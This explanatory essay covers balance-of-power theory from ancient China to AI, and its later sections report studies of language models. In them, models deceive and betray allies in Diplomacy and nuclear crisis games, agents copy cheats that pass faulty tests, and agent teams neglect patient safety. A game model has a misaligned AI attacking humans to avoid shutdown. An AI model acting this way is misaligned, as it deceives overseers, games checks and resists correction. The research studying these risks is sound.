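Free-riding explains part of this. Suppose six states each value their own survival at 20, and each state that joins an alliance gives up 3 to raise the chance of stopping Qin by 10 percentage points. A state gains only 2 from its own decision to join, so it stays out, even though each state would gain 12 and give up 3 if all six joined. A state that valued survival at 40 would join, but its net gain would be only 1, so Qin could keep it out with a modest bribe.

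Qin bribed and deceived its rivals. In 312 BCE it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with Qi, the other leading power. The king accepted, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. Chu attacked in revenge, lost, and had to give up 600 *li* of its own. In 247 BCE an alliance under a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

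The six states also faced more than one threat. For decades Qi looked more dangerous than Qin, and the alliance that crushed Qi in 284 BCE removed one of the few states that could have resisted Qin. By 257 BCE Qin held about half the territory in the system, and even the six together could no longer match it. In the coalition models described earlier, states change sides before a leader passes the halfway mark, but China's rulers often couldn't tell who was strongest or act in time.

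After that point, resisting Qin no longer made sense for a state acting alone. Qin conquered the last six rivals between 230 and 221 BCE. Its dynasty collapsed in 206 BCE after overtaxing its subjects and attacking peoples beyond its borders, but the system of rival states didn't return permanently. The Han dynasty rebuilt the empire using Qin's administrative system.

### Why did Europe stay divided?

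European rulers were as ambitious as Qin's, so Hui looks for the difference in how they raised money and troops. France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices. These methods produced large armies quickly but left rulers close to bankruptcy, with too few capable officials to govern what they conquered. Wars therefore tended to leave each side roughly where it had started. On this account, Europe's early balance owed as much to the weakness of the strongest states as to resistance from the others.

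Revolutionary France then introduced conscription, national taxation and promotion by merit, and by 1810 Napoleon had come close to dominating the continent. Hui argues that he failed where Qin succeeded partly because France's reforms were so sudden and alarming that everyone could see the threat, whereas Qin had grown slowly while Qi was the more prominent power. Napoleon also relied on allies for half of the 600,000 troops he took into Russia in 1812, and many of those allies later deserted him. Qin's army against Chu was reportedly the same size, but Qin raised it entirely from its own population.

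Others argue that Napoleon defeated himself by expanding too far. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule a whole system must eventually attack neutrals and allies, so what matters is whether the attacks come in the right order. She also rejects explanations based on terrain, weapons and culture. China had large rivers and mountain ranges too, artillery should have made conquest easier in Europe, and the European states shared a civilisation much as the Chinese ones did.

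Hui's reply about terrain is the least convincing, because none of Qin's rivals was an island. Britain could survive a French victory on land and pay others to keep fighting. Kaufman and colleagues describe a related argument that new powers at Europe's edges, above all Russia and the United States, restored the balance whenever a state at the centre grew too strong. In China, Qin was itself the power at the edge. We can't tell from two cases that differ in so many ways which difference mattered most, and Hui says her theory can't predict outcomes. But it does suggest that an ambitious state would want to know whether one victory will make the next easier.

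### What the leader wants

States may also tolerate a leader that doesn't want their land. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compared alliances in Europe with alliances against the leading sea power over five centuries. States often combined against strong land powers in Europe. At sea, opposing coalitions were fewer and smaller when power was more concentrated, and more states allied with the leader than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

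This helps to explain why other states responded mildly to American power after the Cold War. *Unrest Assured* (2011) recounts that Waltz and others expected new great powers to restore the balance soon, and that William Wohlforth challenged this view in 1999. By 2026, no broad military coalition had formed against the United States. The political scientist Stephen Walt has long argued that states respond to threats, which depend on distance and apparent intentions as well as strength. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (Foreign Policy, 2026), he asks whether friendly states are beginning to balance against Washington, and blames the possible change on the Trump administration's conduct.

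If intentions matter, a strong state can reduce opposition by showing restraint. In East Asia, for example, China was by far the largest power for most of the period from 1300 to 1900. For most of that time, Korea and Vietnam accepted a lower rank without becoming Chinese provinces. In the volume by Kaufman and colleagues, David Kang attributes the order's stability to trade and shared ideas about rank as well as to China's size.

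### Winners who accept limits

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that a state that has just won a major war can gain by limiting its own power. It can dominate the other states, leave them alone, or offer them a bargain in which it accepts rules and gives them a say in its decisions, and they agree to cooperate. The winner offers the bargain because its lead won't last, and rules it sets while it is strong may still favour it when it has weakened. It also spends less on coercion in the meantime.

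Suppose the winner compares two long periods, one while it is strong and one after the others have recovered, and gives them equal weight. Coercion would give it 65 in the first period and 35 in the second, after its costs. An agreed order would give it 55 in each. The winner prefers the order because it yields a total of 110, compared with 100 from coercion. If the others may abandon the rules once they recover, leaving the winner with 35 in the second period, it prefers the order only if they are more than 50 percent likely to keep the rules.

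If the winner expects to stay as strong as it is now, coercion is worth 65 in each period, or 130 in total, which is more than the 110 it would get from the order. Ikenberry's argument therefore explains restraint by a leader that expects to decline. A leader that cares little about the second period, like one that expects to stay strong, has reason to take what it can now.

The other states also need a reason to believe that the winner will restrain itself. Ikenberry thinks institutions provide one because they are hard to replace once governments have organised their policies around them. He also thinks democracies are more credible partners because foreigners can watch their debates and lobby their officials.

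In 1815 the states that had beaten Napoleon let France keep roughly its 1790 borders, and in 1818 they admitted it to their meetings. Britain, the richest of them, returned several captured colonies, including Java, and joined an alliance that provided for regular consultation. The great powers didn't fight one another again until the Crimean War of the 1850s. But the regular congresses ended in 1822, after Britain refused to help suppress revolutions abroad. Ikenberry treats 1815 as a partial success, because autocratic governments couldn't make very convincing commitments to restrain themselves.

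The settlement after 1945 went much further. The United States produced roughly half of the world's manufactures, and it helped set up the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and, in 1949, NATO. It also gave western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan. Its allies gained protection and regular access to American decision-making, and many of them asked for a larger American presence. The rules still favoured the United States, which had a veto in the UN Security Council and the largest vote in the IMF.

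### Do the rules bind the strong?

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and self-interest, doubt that such institutions restrain anyone. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. On this view, strong states follow the rules when it suits them. In 1971, for example, President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold, which ended a central commitment of the postwar monetary system, and nobody could make him resume.

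The American record at the World Trade Organization supports both sides. President George W. Bush imposed steel tariffs in 2002, and the organization's judges ruled against them in November 2003. The European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, and Bush withdrew the tariffs the next month. The strongest member followed the rule because others could enforce it together. But from 2017 the American government blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear cases.

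Ignoring institutions can still be expensive. The Security Council authorised the use of force against Iraq in 1990, and other governments paid about $54 billion of the war's $61 billion cost. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without such approval, it paid most of the cost itself. The comparison is imperfect because Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had urgent reasons of their own to pay for the first war. It suggests that the rules made acting alone more expensive, which can matter to a state choosing between shares even if the expense can't stop a state willing to pay it.

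The Cold War makes Ikenberry's main case harder to judge, because the United States needed allies against the Soviet Union and might have treated them well anyway. In his favour, governments agreed on the monetary institutions in 1944, before that rivalry had hardened, and NATO outlived the Soviet Union. A realist can answer that NATO survived because it remained useful to Washington. Both accounts predict that a leader will restrain itself while it benefits from doing so. A better test is whether it still does when it would gain by breaking a rule and could easily get away with it.

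### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States seems to have been in that position between 1945 and August 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It could expect to lose this advantage, which gave it the declining state's motive for preventive war. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy the capacity of any country it didn't trust to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control.

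The American government tried to get international control of nuclear weapons by agreement. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb and destroy existing ones first, and arrange controls afterward.

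Each proposal would have required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have kept their expertise if the deal collapsed. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before they had any way to detect a secret programme. Talks stalled by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists kept working on a bomb.

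There are three common explanations for why the United States did not start a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The first is that its arsenal was too small to win one. Declassified figures put it at 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Each early bomb took a team of 39 people about two days to assemble, and only about thirty aircraft could carry them. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack with 133 bombs would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

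The second explanation is the strength of Soviet ground forces. Harmon's committee also concluded that the bombing wouldn't seriously weaken the Soviet army's ability to advance into western Europe. The United States had cut its own forces from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, and it might have lost its allies at the start of a war meant to protect both them and itself. Western officials probably overestimated Soviet strength, since many Soviet divisions existed partly on paper, but they based their decisions on what they believed at the time.

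The third explanation is moral. In August 1945 Truman halted atomic attacks on Japan and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. *NSC 68*, a secret strategy paper from April 1950, said a surprise attack on the Soviet Union would be repugnant to many Americans. But it also argued that such an attack probably wouldn't work, so it can't show which reason was decisive.

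The first section's inequality helps separate these reasons. Suppose American leaders valued continued peace at 0.7, a failed war at 0.2 and a successful one at 1. They would attack only if their chance of success was above about 63 percent, and their small arsenal kept that chance low. If a successful war meant the devastation of Europe, its value might fall to 0.8, which would raise the threshold to 83 percent. If horror at the killing lowered the value of a successful war below 0.7, no chance of success would be high enough for them to attack.

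Leaders also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did, so they had less reason to hurry. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month.

Later events suggest that the small American arsenal doesn't fully explain why the United States held back. By 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five, so the American advantage in usable weapons was larger than it had been during most of the monopoly. Some officers and officials called for preventive war. But the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he spoke publicly about attacking Soviet nuclear sites, and Truman rejected preventive war in a radio address that September. Moral objections and the comfort of the existing peace probably contributed to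 this restraint.

Even so, the Soviet army could still have overrun much of Europe, and no American planner could promise a quick victory. The United States had a monopoly on one weapon but was far from dominant. Its restraint shows that a state with a great advantage may decline a war that would bring heavy losses and an uncertain outcome. It is much weaker evidence of how a state would act if it were sure of winning with few losses.

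## What do experiments with people and AI systems show?

Experimenters can give people or AI systems a dispute and change one condition at a time, which historians can't do with past cases such as the American nuclear monopoly. The political scientist Kai Quek did this in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) to test two of Fearon's explanations for war separately. A commitment problem sharply raised the rate of conflict, while private information added little.

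### People who bargain under threat

*Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) tested whether unequal strength alone makes bargaining fail. In Munich, 288 people played 30 rounds with changing partners, each over a prize of 549 points. If a pair didn't agree, both players bought "effort", and each player's chance of winning was their share of the total effort. A unit of effort cost the two players 4 and 5 points in nearly equal pairs and 2 and 7 points in very unequal pairs, and both players knew these costs.

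Some pairs received a proposed split that reflected their strengths, and they fought if either player rejected it. In other pairs, both players named a demand at the same time and fought if the demands totaled more than the prize.

| How they bargained | Conflict, nearly equal pairs | Conflict, very unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed split | 34% | 36% |
| Simultaneous demands | 27% | 53% |

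Inequality in strength made no significant difference when players only had to accept or reject a split, but it doubled the rate of conflict when they made their own demands. Nearly equal players could both settle for half. In a very unequal pair, the stronger player could expect about 333 points from fighting, more than half the prize, so the two had to guess at some other division.

In every version of the experiment, some splits would have given both players more than fighting, yet at least a quarter of pairs fought. Weaker players rejected the proposed splits more often than stronger ones did. In a very unequal pair, the weaker player gave up 122 points for a fight worth about 27 on average. Fighting was the weaker player's only chance to finish ahead, so Herbst and colleagues suggest that some people care about rank. If so, a strong agent may have to offer its rivals more than they could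 expect to win by force.

Equal strength doesn't prevent conflict over an unequal deal. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, studied allies who win together and then have to divide the spoils. According to Herbst and colleagues, conflict between equally strong former allies rose from 24 to 55 percent when the proposed split was 70–30 instead of equal. This matches Powell's prediction that war is least likely when the division of benefits matches the division of power. Joining forces may also make people more aggressive. Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023), in *Do groups fight more?*, found that people chose conflict more often when they would fight in a group than alone, even though the expected money from fighting was the same.

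### When winners gain a lasting advantage

In the Los Angeles experiment described earlier, most players chose to fight when victory would free them from paying for arms in later rounds. Abbink (2019) reports a more peaceful result from a game in which players decide how many weapons to buy. The player with more weapons can pay to strike, which destroys almost all of the victim's earning power and the victim's ability to strike back. A balance of power was effective at keeping the peace, and deterrence worked better when players couldn't see each other's stockpiles. Trade made attacks less likely but didn't necessarily stop the arms race.

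The rules probably explain much of the difference. In Los Angeles, either player could force a fight, but in the weapons game only the better-armed player could attack, so matching a rival's arsenal prevented the rival from attacking.

Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), in *War and Peace*, studied a gradual power shift. In each of 21 periods, two players split a pie equally unless one of them challenges the split. A challenge destroys part of the pie, and the players' relative strengths determine how they divide the rest. The rising player's strength grows from 0.2 to 0.8, while the established player's falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Players who care only about money should challenge whenever they are much stronger, so the established player should challenge in the first eight periods and the rising player in the last eight. Whether the pie grows or shrinks over time shouldn't change this.

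Conflict was most common when the pie shrank and least common when it grew. It was significantly rarer than the theory predicts only when the pie grew. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an established player holds back if it expects the rival to show the same restraint after overtaking it. With a growing pie, those later periods are also the most valuable. Ikenberry's postwar winner has a similar reason for restraint, but in the experiment no institution made the rival reciprocate.

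### Do language models balance or try to dominate?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play the same kinds of games, and researchers have also asked them for advice. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave 400 foreign-policy scenarios to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. A quarter of the scenarios concerned alliances. In each of these, the models chose between balancing against a threat and one of three alternatives, which were joining the stronger side, leaving the balancing to others, or "power maximisation", meaning an aggressive bid for hegemony.

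Balancing was all seven models' most common advice to each of the five great powers in the analysis. Power maximisation was usually the least common, though not when Qwen2 72B advised China, the United States or India. But every alliance question offered a choice between balancing and one of three alternatives. A model that answered at random would therefore recommend balancing half the time and each alternative about 17 percent of the time, if the alternatives came up equally often.

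The advice also depended on the country. When the only choice was whether to use force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller Llama recommended force more than half the time for the United States and Britain. No model recommended it that often for China, India or Russia. The advice probably reflected patterns in the models' training data at least as much as a general attitude to power.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven powers negotiate in private, move at the same time and can break any promise. A player wins by capturing more than half of the map's supply centres. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each tested model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. After each round of negotiation, the players rated one another on a scale from enemy to ally. Players typically gave a rival worse ratings as its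 army grew, as balance-of-power theory would suggest, although worse ratings don't show that they allied against the leader.

OpenAI's o3 kept good relations even when it was strong. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 was almost as successful but much less popular, and it had the highest betrayal rate of the four models compared on reliability. When the researchers removed negotiation from the game, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, to 3.1. Duffy and colleagues suspected that friendships had made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. If they are right, negotiation restrained the stronger player even though nobody could enforce its promises.

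Instructions had a large effect too. With prompts that urged constant attack, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. Diplomacy defines success as dominance, so a model that tries to conquer the board is pursuing the goal it was given. Its play is evidence of how it pursues control, but not of whether it would seek control if it could choose its own goal.

Crisis simulations give players more ways to compromise. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models often announced one thing and did another. None ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when losing, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than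 compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides found each other's threats credible.

The results reversed when games had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against the other models without a deadline but only a third with one, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to 75 percent. When a game has a known end, players don't have to worry about what happens after it, so a player that has been patient may have reason to gamble. But each model played only 12 games against the others, and the deadline games also used different scenarios.

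Coalition experiments have barely tested the theory of purges. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, had GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3 sort themselves into teams according to their skills. With ordinary prompts, 42 percent of the results were stable, meaning no single agent wanted to switch teams. With a prompt that led the models through comparing teams step by step, 73 percent were stable. The agents could not eliminate a teammate, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether AIs would protect a partner to protect themselves.

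The models often gave different answers when they compared the same two similar teams again, a weakness that could matter for any AI coalition. Guo and colleagues argue that stability depends more on consistent answers than on perfect reasoning. For example, if a coalition depends on five close decisions and its members make each one consistently 90 percent of the time, all five will go the expected way only 59 percent of the time. In the earlier example of agents 3, 4 and 5, one mistaken vote by agent 3 would be enough to start a purge.

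### Do AI agents check one another?

A system of checks works only if its members notice violations and respond to them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this using programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to write code specially to pass the test, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' work, which usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted it.

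Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The table combines results from several of them.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
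| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

Every agent had the rule in its instructions, but labelling a cheat as accepted made breaking the rule seem allowed. The citizens in Weingast's model have a similar problem when they disagree about what counts as a violation. Early warnings helped much more than late ones. In networks of 256 agents where no cheat was labelled as accepted, cheating reached 30 percent when honest agents stayed silent and 12 percent when they posted warnings.

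Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. So one good result doesn't show that a company's models will generally police each other.

Teams of agents can also neglect a problem without any agent cheating. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked five Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep costs low, but doing both was impossible. A single agent usually put more weight on safety than a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model. With Mythos Preview,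 the most capable of the five, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. But on a second task, building a news recommender, the same model had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients and to try to fix it. These three differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the five models.

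| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (could be chance) |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points |

The safety lead was a programmer who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. Using the lead alone worked better with some models than with others, and the combination was the most reliable. Dividing power among many agents therefore isn't enough to create a check if none of them has the duty and authority to act. But the most successful remedy also gave one agent more power than its colleagues. All the agents shared the same goal, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the safety lead itself needs oversight.

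### Trained disposition or strategic choice?

An AI may decline to take control out of calculation or because of a trained aversion. To tell which, a researcher could keep the model and its instructions fixed, raise only the chance of success, and see whether the model still declines.

None of these experiments quite did that. Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to copy cheats looks like a trained disposition, because seeing a cheat succeed made no difference. But cheating would have gained it only a passing grade, and the instructions offered an honest alternative. A larger reward might have changed its behaviour.

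Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, openly trains for such dispositions. It publishes a constitution describing the values and conduct it wants Claude to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It notes that people who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of those many hands. Claude is to judge legitimacy by whether someone gains power through a fair process, remains accountable to bodies such as courts, and acts openly. Anthropic also asks Claude not to seek unauthorised power for itself.

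This resembles the joint refusal that Myerson and Weingast describe. It could fail in a way that human refusal usually doesn't, because millions of copies of one model may all make the same mistake. The constitution is also evidence only of what Anthropic wants, and Claude may behave differently. Srinivasan and colleagues used the constitution to choose the ethical standards for another test, in which agents wrote consulting proposals for clients. The clients' requests ranged from managing factory waste to evading sanctions. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored worse on those standards than a single Opus 4.1 agent. Adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of command raised the teams' score above the single agent's.

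In all these studies the stakes were small or imaginary. The players in Munich earned about 26 euros on average, and a language model loses nothing when its fictional country is destroyed. It may also recognise the crisis as fiction and play the leader as a character. Even so, aggression in a simulation is more informative than restraint. If a model launches a nuclear attack, it can plan one, and its training doesn't always prevent it from choosing one. Restraint could mean that the model objects to domination, suspects a test or plays badly. In Diplomacy, Mistral-Small told its units to stay where they were in 59 percent of its orders, which could be mistaken for peacefulness. Duffy and colleagues thought the model had probably seen too little Diplomacy strategy in training, and more aggressive prompts cut the figure to 24 percent.

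## How could trade, law and verification make restraint pay?

Governments and companies can change the payoffs that real agents face, whereas the payoffs in an experiment are fixed by the experimenter. Trade and law can make the share an agent gets peacefully more valuable, and verification can make the agent more confident that others will honour that share.

### Why both sides might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein imagine that no law governs relations between humanity and a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's. Each side can attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Switching the AI off or retraining it counts as an attack. Humanity's payoff comes first in each cell.

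| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If the AI leaves people alone, they get 5,000 by attacking it and 3,000 by leaving it alone too. If it attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking as well and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

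Only the order of the numbers matters, and it reflects the assumption that striking first brings a large advantage. If a surprise attack failed so often that it was worth less than 3,000, neither side would attack a peaceful rival, and peace would be possible without any new law. Salib and Goldstein also assume that the AI has "moderate power", meaning that it has some chance of escaping human control but would risk something by fighting.

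Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be switched off or reprogrammed helps a little. If people make the AI work for them but respect this right, they get 3,500 and it gets 1,500, so it would rather obey than fight for 1,000. But people lose as much as the AI gains from this right, so it has reason to doubt that they will keep their word.

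The arrangement is also fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough to satisfy both.

### Many small trades instead of one treaty

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which companies already have. A court could then enforce an AI's contract to exchange a vaccine design for computing time. A contract not to attack would still be useless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to punish it.

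In the model, each side gets 3 from a completed trade and 1 if no trade takes place. Without a contract, a side that takes what it was promised and gives nothing back gets 5, so neither side trades. With a contract, a side that cheats has to pay compensation and ends up with 2, so both sides deliver. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than a surprise attack would bring.

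The model makes peace more attractive in one respect, by fixing an attacker's total at 5,000 no matter when it attacks. An AI that attacks after 1,000 trades therefore gives up the 3,000 it has already earned. If it could keep those earnings, it would compare the 5,000 only with what it would earn from the remaining trades.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that it would only increase the number of trades required. That is true only for very patient agents. If an agent values each trade at a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI must value next year at more than about 80 percent of this year, and with one trade a year, at more than 99.94 percent. Peace therefore depends on the trades being large or frequent, as well as on the right to make them.

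Even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack, each side will attack if it expects the other to. The table shows how confident each must be that the other will stay peaceful.

| Value of continued trade to each side | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

The more valuable trade is, the less trust peace requires. Salib and Goldstein would also build trust by granting AIs the rights before they are strong enough to threaten anyone. People could exploit such weak systems instead of paying them, so payment would be evidence of good faith.

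Trade can also keep an agent from attacking because it fears decline. In the earlier two-period example, A attacked its rising rival because war was worth 1.3 to it and peace at most 1.1. If peace also brought A trade worth more than 0.15 in each period, A would not attack, even if B left it none of tomorrow's prize.

But an AI can spend its profits on becoming stronger, which makes the power shift larger. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs the right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They would also forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence. Courts can fine an AI that breaks these rules if it owns property, because it then has something to lose. Without these limits, trade may only postpone the conflict until the AI is more likely to win.

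Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these findings concern groups whose members have similar abilities. Even among people, trade does not guarantee peace, since Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914.

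### Does comparative advantage protect the weaker side?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that even an AI with alien goals may be better off building wealth lawfully than taking over by force. An AI that wants to make paperclips, for example, can buy steel. It would prefer violence only if it expected to gain more that way after accounting for the damage, the risk of defeat and the loss of its trading partners.

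People and AIs can already talk to each other, so a difference in ability doesn't by itself rule out trade between them. A common objection is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that the obstacle there is communication. Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning places that people can't reach, but we can't explain the job to them or agree on terms.

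The principle of comparative advantage supports Grace's view. Salib and Goldstein illustrate it with Alice, a tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI that wants to find prime numbers might similarly pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, because it has a more valuable use for the computing power.

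Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied to this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Under comparative advantage, two sides can both gain by trading, but the weaker side may still earn too little to live on, and the stronger side may gain more by taking the weaker side's land and materials. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but owners sent many to slaughter because the horses' work no longer paid for their upkeep.

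Yudkowsky also argues that an AI wouldn't spare the Earth merely because it is such a small part of what the AI could have. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but someone with $170 billion won't give a stranger $77 merely because it is a similarly tiny share of their fortune.

Salib and Goldstein accept part of this objection. An AI that is short of energy may prefer to seize the power stations and let people starve, but one that is short of specialised chips would give up less by keeping people alive, because they don't need those chips to survive.

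Three quantities decide the matter for an AI that cares about people only as trading partners. Let T be the value to the AI of continued trade with people, R what it would gain by taking their resources, and C the expected cost of taking them, including the risk of defeat. The AI keeps trading if

**T + C > R**

Comparative advantage shows at most that T, the gain from trade, is above zero. Suppose T is 5 and R, the value of the resources, is 20. The AI trades if C, the cost of taking the resources, is 30, but takes them if C is 2. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when R is large and C is close to zero, while Barnett's requires C to remain substantial. Their disagreement therefore depends more on the cost of taking people's resources than on whether people will have useful work to do.

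Law can raise C, but only while someone is strong enough to enforce it. Other AIs might enforce it if they also own property and think an AI that robs people may rob them next. Like the courtiers in Myerson's theory, they might instead protect one another and treat people as outsiders.

### Committing before the bargaining starts

Trade gives agents a reason to keep their promises, and verification lets them check each other's promises before relying on them. Incompatible commitments can still cause a fight, as in the earlier dispute between A and B.

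*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, who want to divide a resource. Each hands the bargaining to a "program", a procedure that takes account of what the other side's program will do. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's will give in. Otherwise, it might accept no less than half and fight if they can't agree.

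If Bob's program always gives in, Alice gets everything. If Bob uses the same program as Alice, neither can prove that the other will give in, and they can settle on half each. If Bob has committed to accepting no less than 70 percent, they fight.

Deciding when to commit is therefore difficult. If Alice waits, Bob may lock in a high demand first, but if she commits at once, she may bind herself to a crude program that fights when a better one would have reached a deal.

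Partial commitments might avoid this problem. Alice could commit early to treating both sides alike but leave the details for later. She could also hand her decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular theory of rational choice, or to one with a "surrogate goal". A surrogate goal is an extra goal that gives others something harmless to threaten, so carrying out the threat destroys little of real value.

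Alice might avoid learning about Bob's commitments until she is ready to make her own. If Bob knows that she can't see an early demand, he has less reason to make one. But Bob can do the same, and the two might then commit to incompatible demands.

DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information, so the model can't show how an agent would convince others that it will keep its commitments. For example, if Alice delegates to a successor, Bob has to verify what the successor wants and that Alice can't overrule it or build another.

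### Chips that enforce an agreement

States face the same problem when they promise to limit their AI development, because a rival can't easily see what happens inside a data centre. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a tamper-resistant processor to AI chips. The processor could prove how a state had used a chip without revealing the state's secrets, and block computations that broke an agreed rule.

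They list several ways to use such chips to keep any state from getting too far ahead. States could cap the computing power or data used to train a model, or cap the finished model's abilities. They could require the leader to share its best models, or give each bloc the power to disable much of the others' AI hardware. The threat of disabling that hardware would give weaker states some leverage, even if they never did it.

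Caps on computing power are fairly easy to check, but they become less restrictive over time. If better algorithms doubled what developers could achieve with the same computing power each year, then after three years a model trained under the cap would match one that had needed eight times as much computing power at the start. Caps on ability would avoid this problem, but Aarne and Petrie point out that such caps require tests that still work when developers try to cheat, which are much harder to build.

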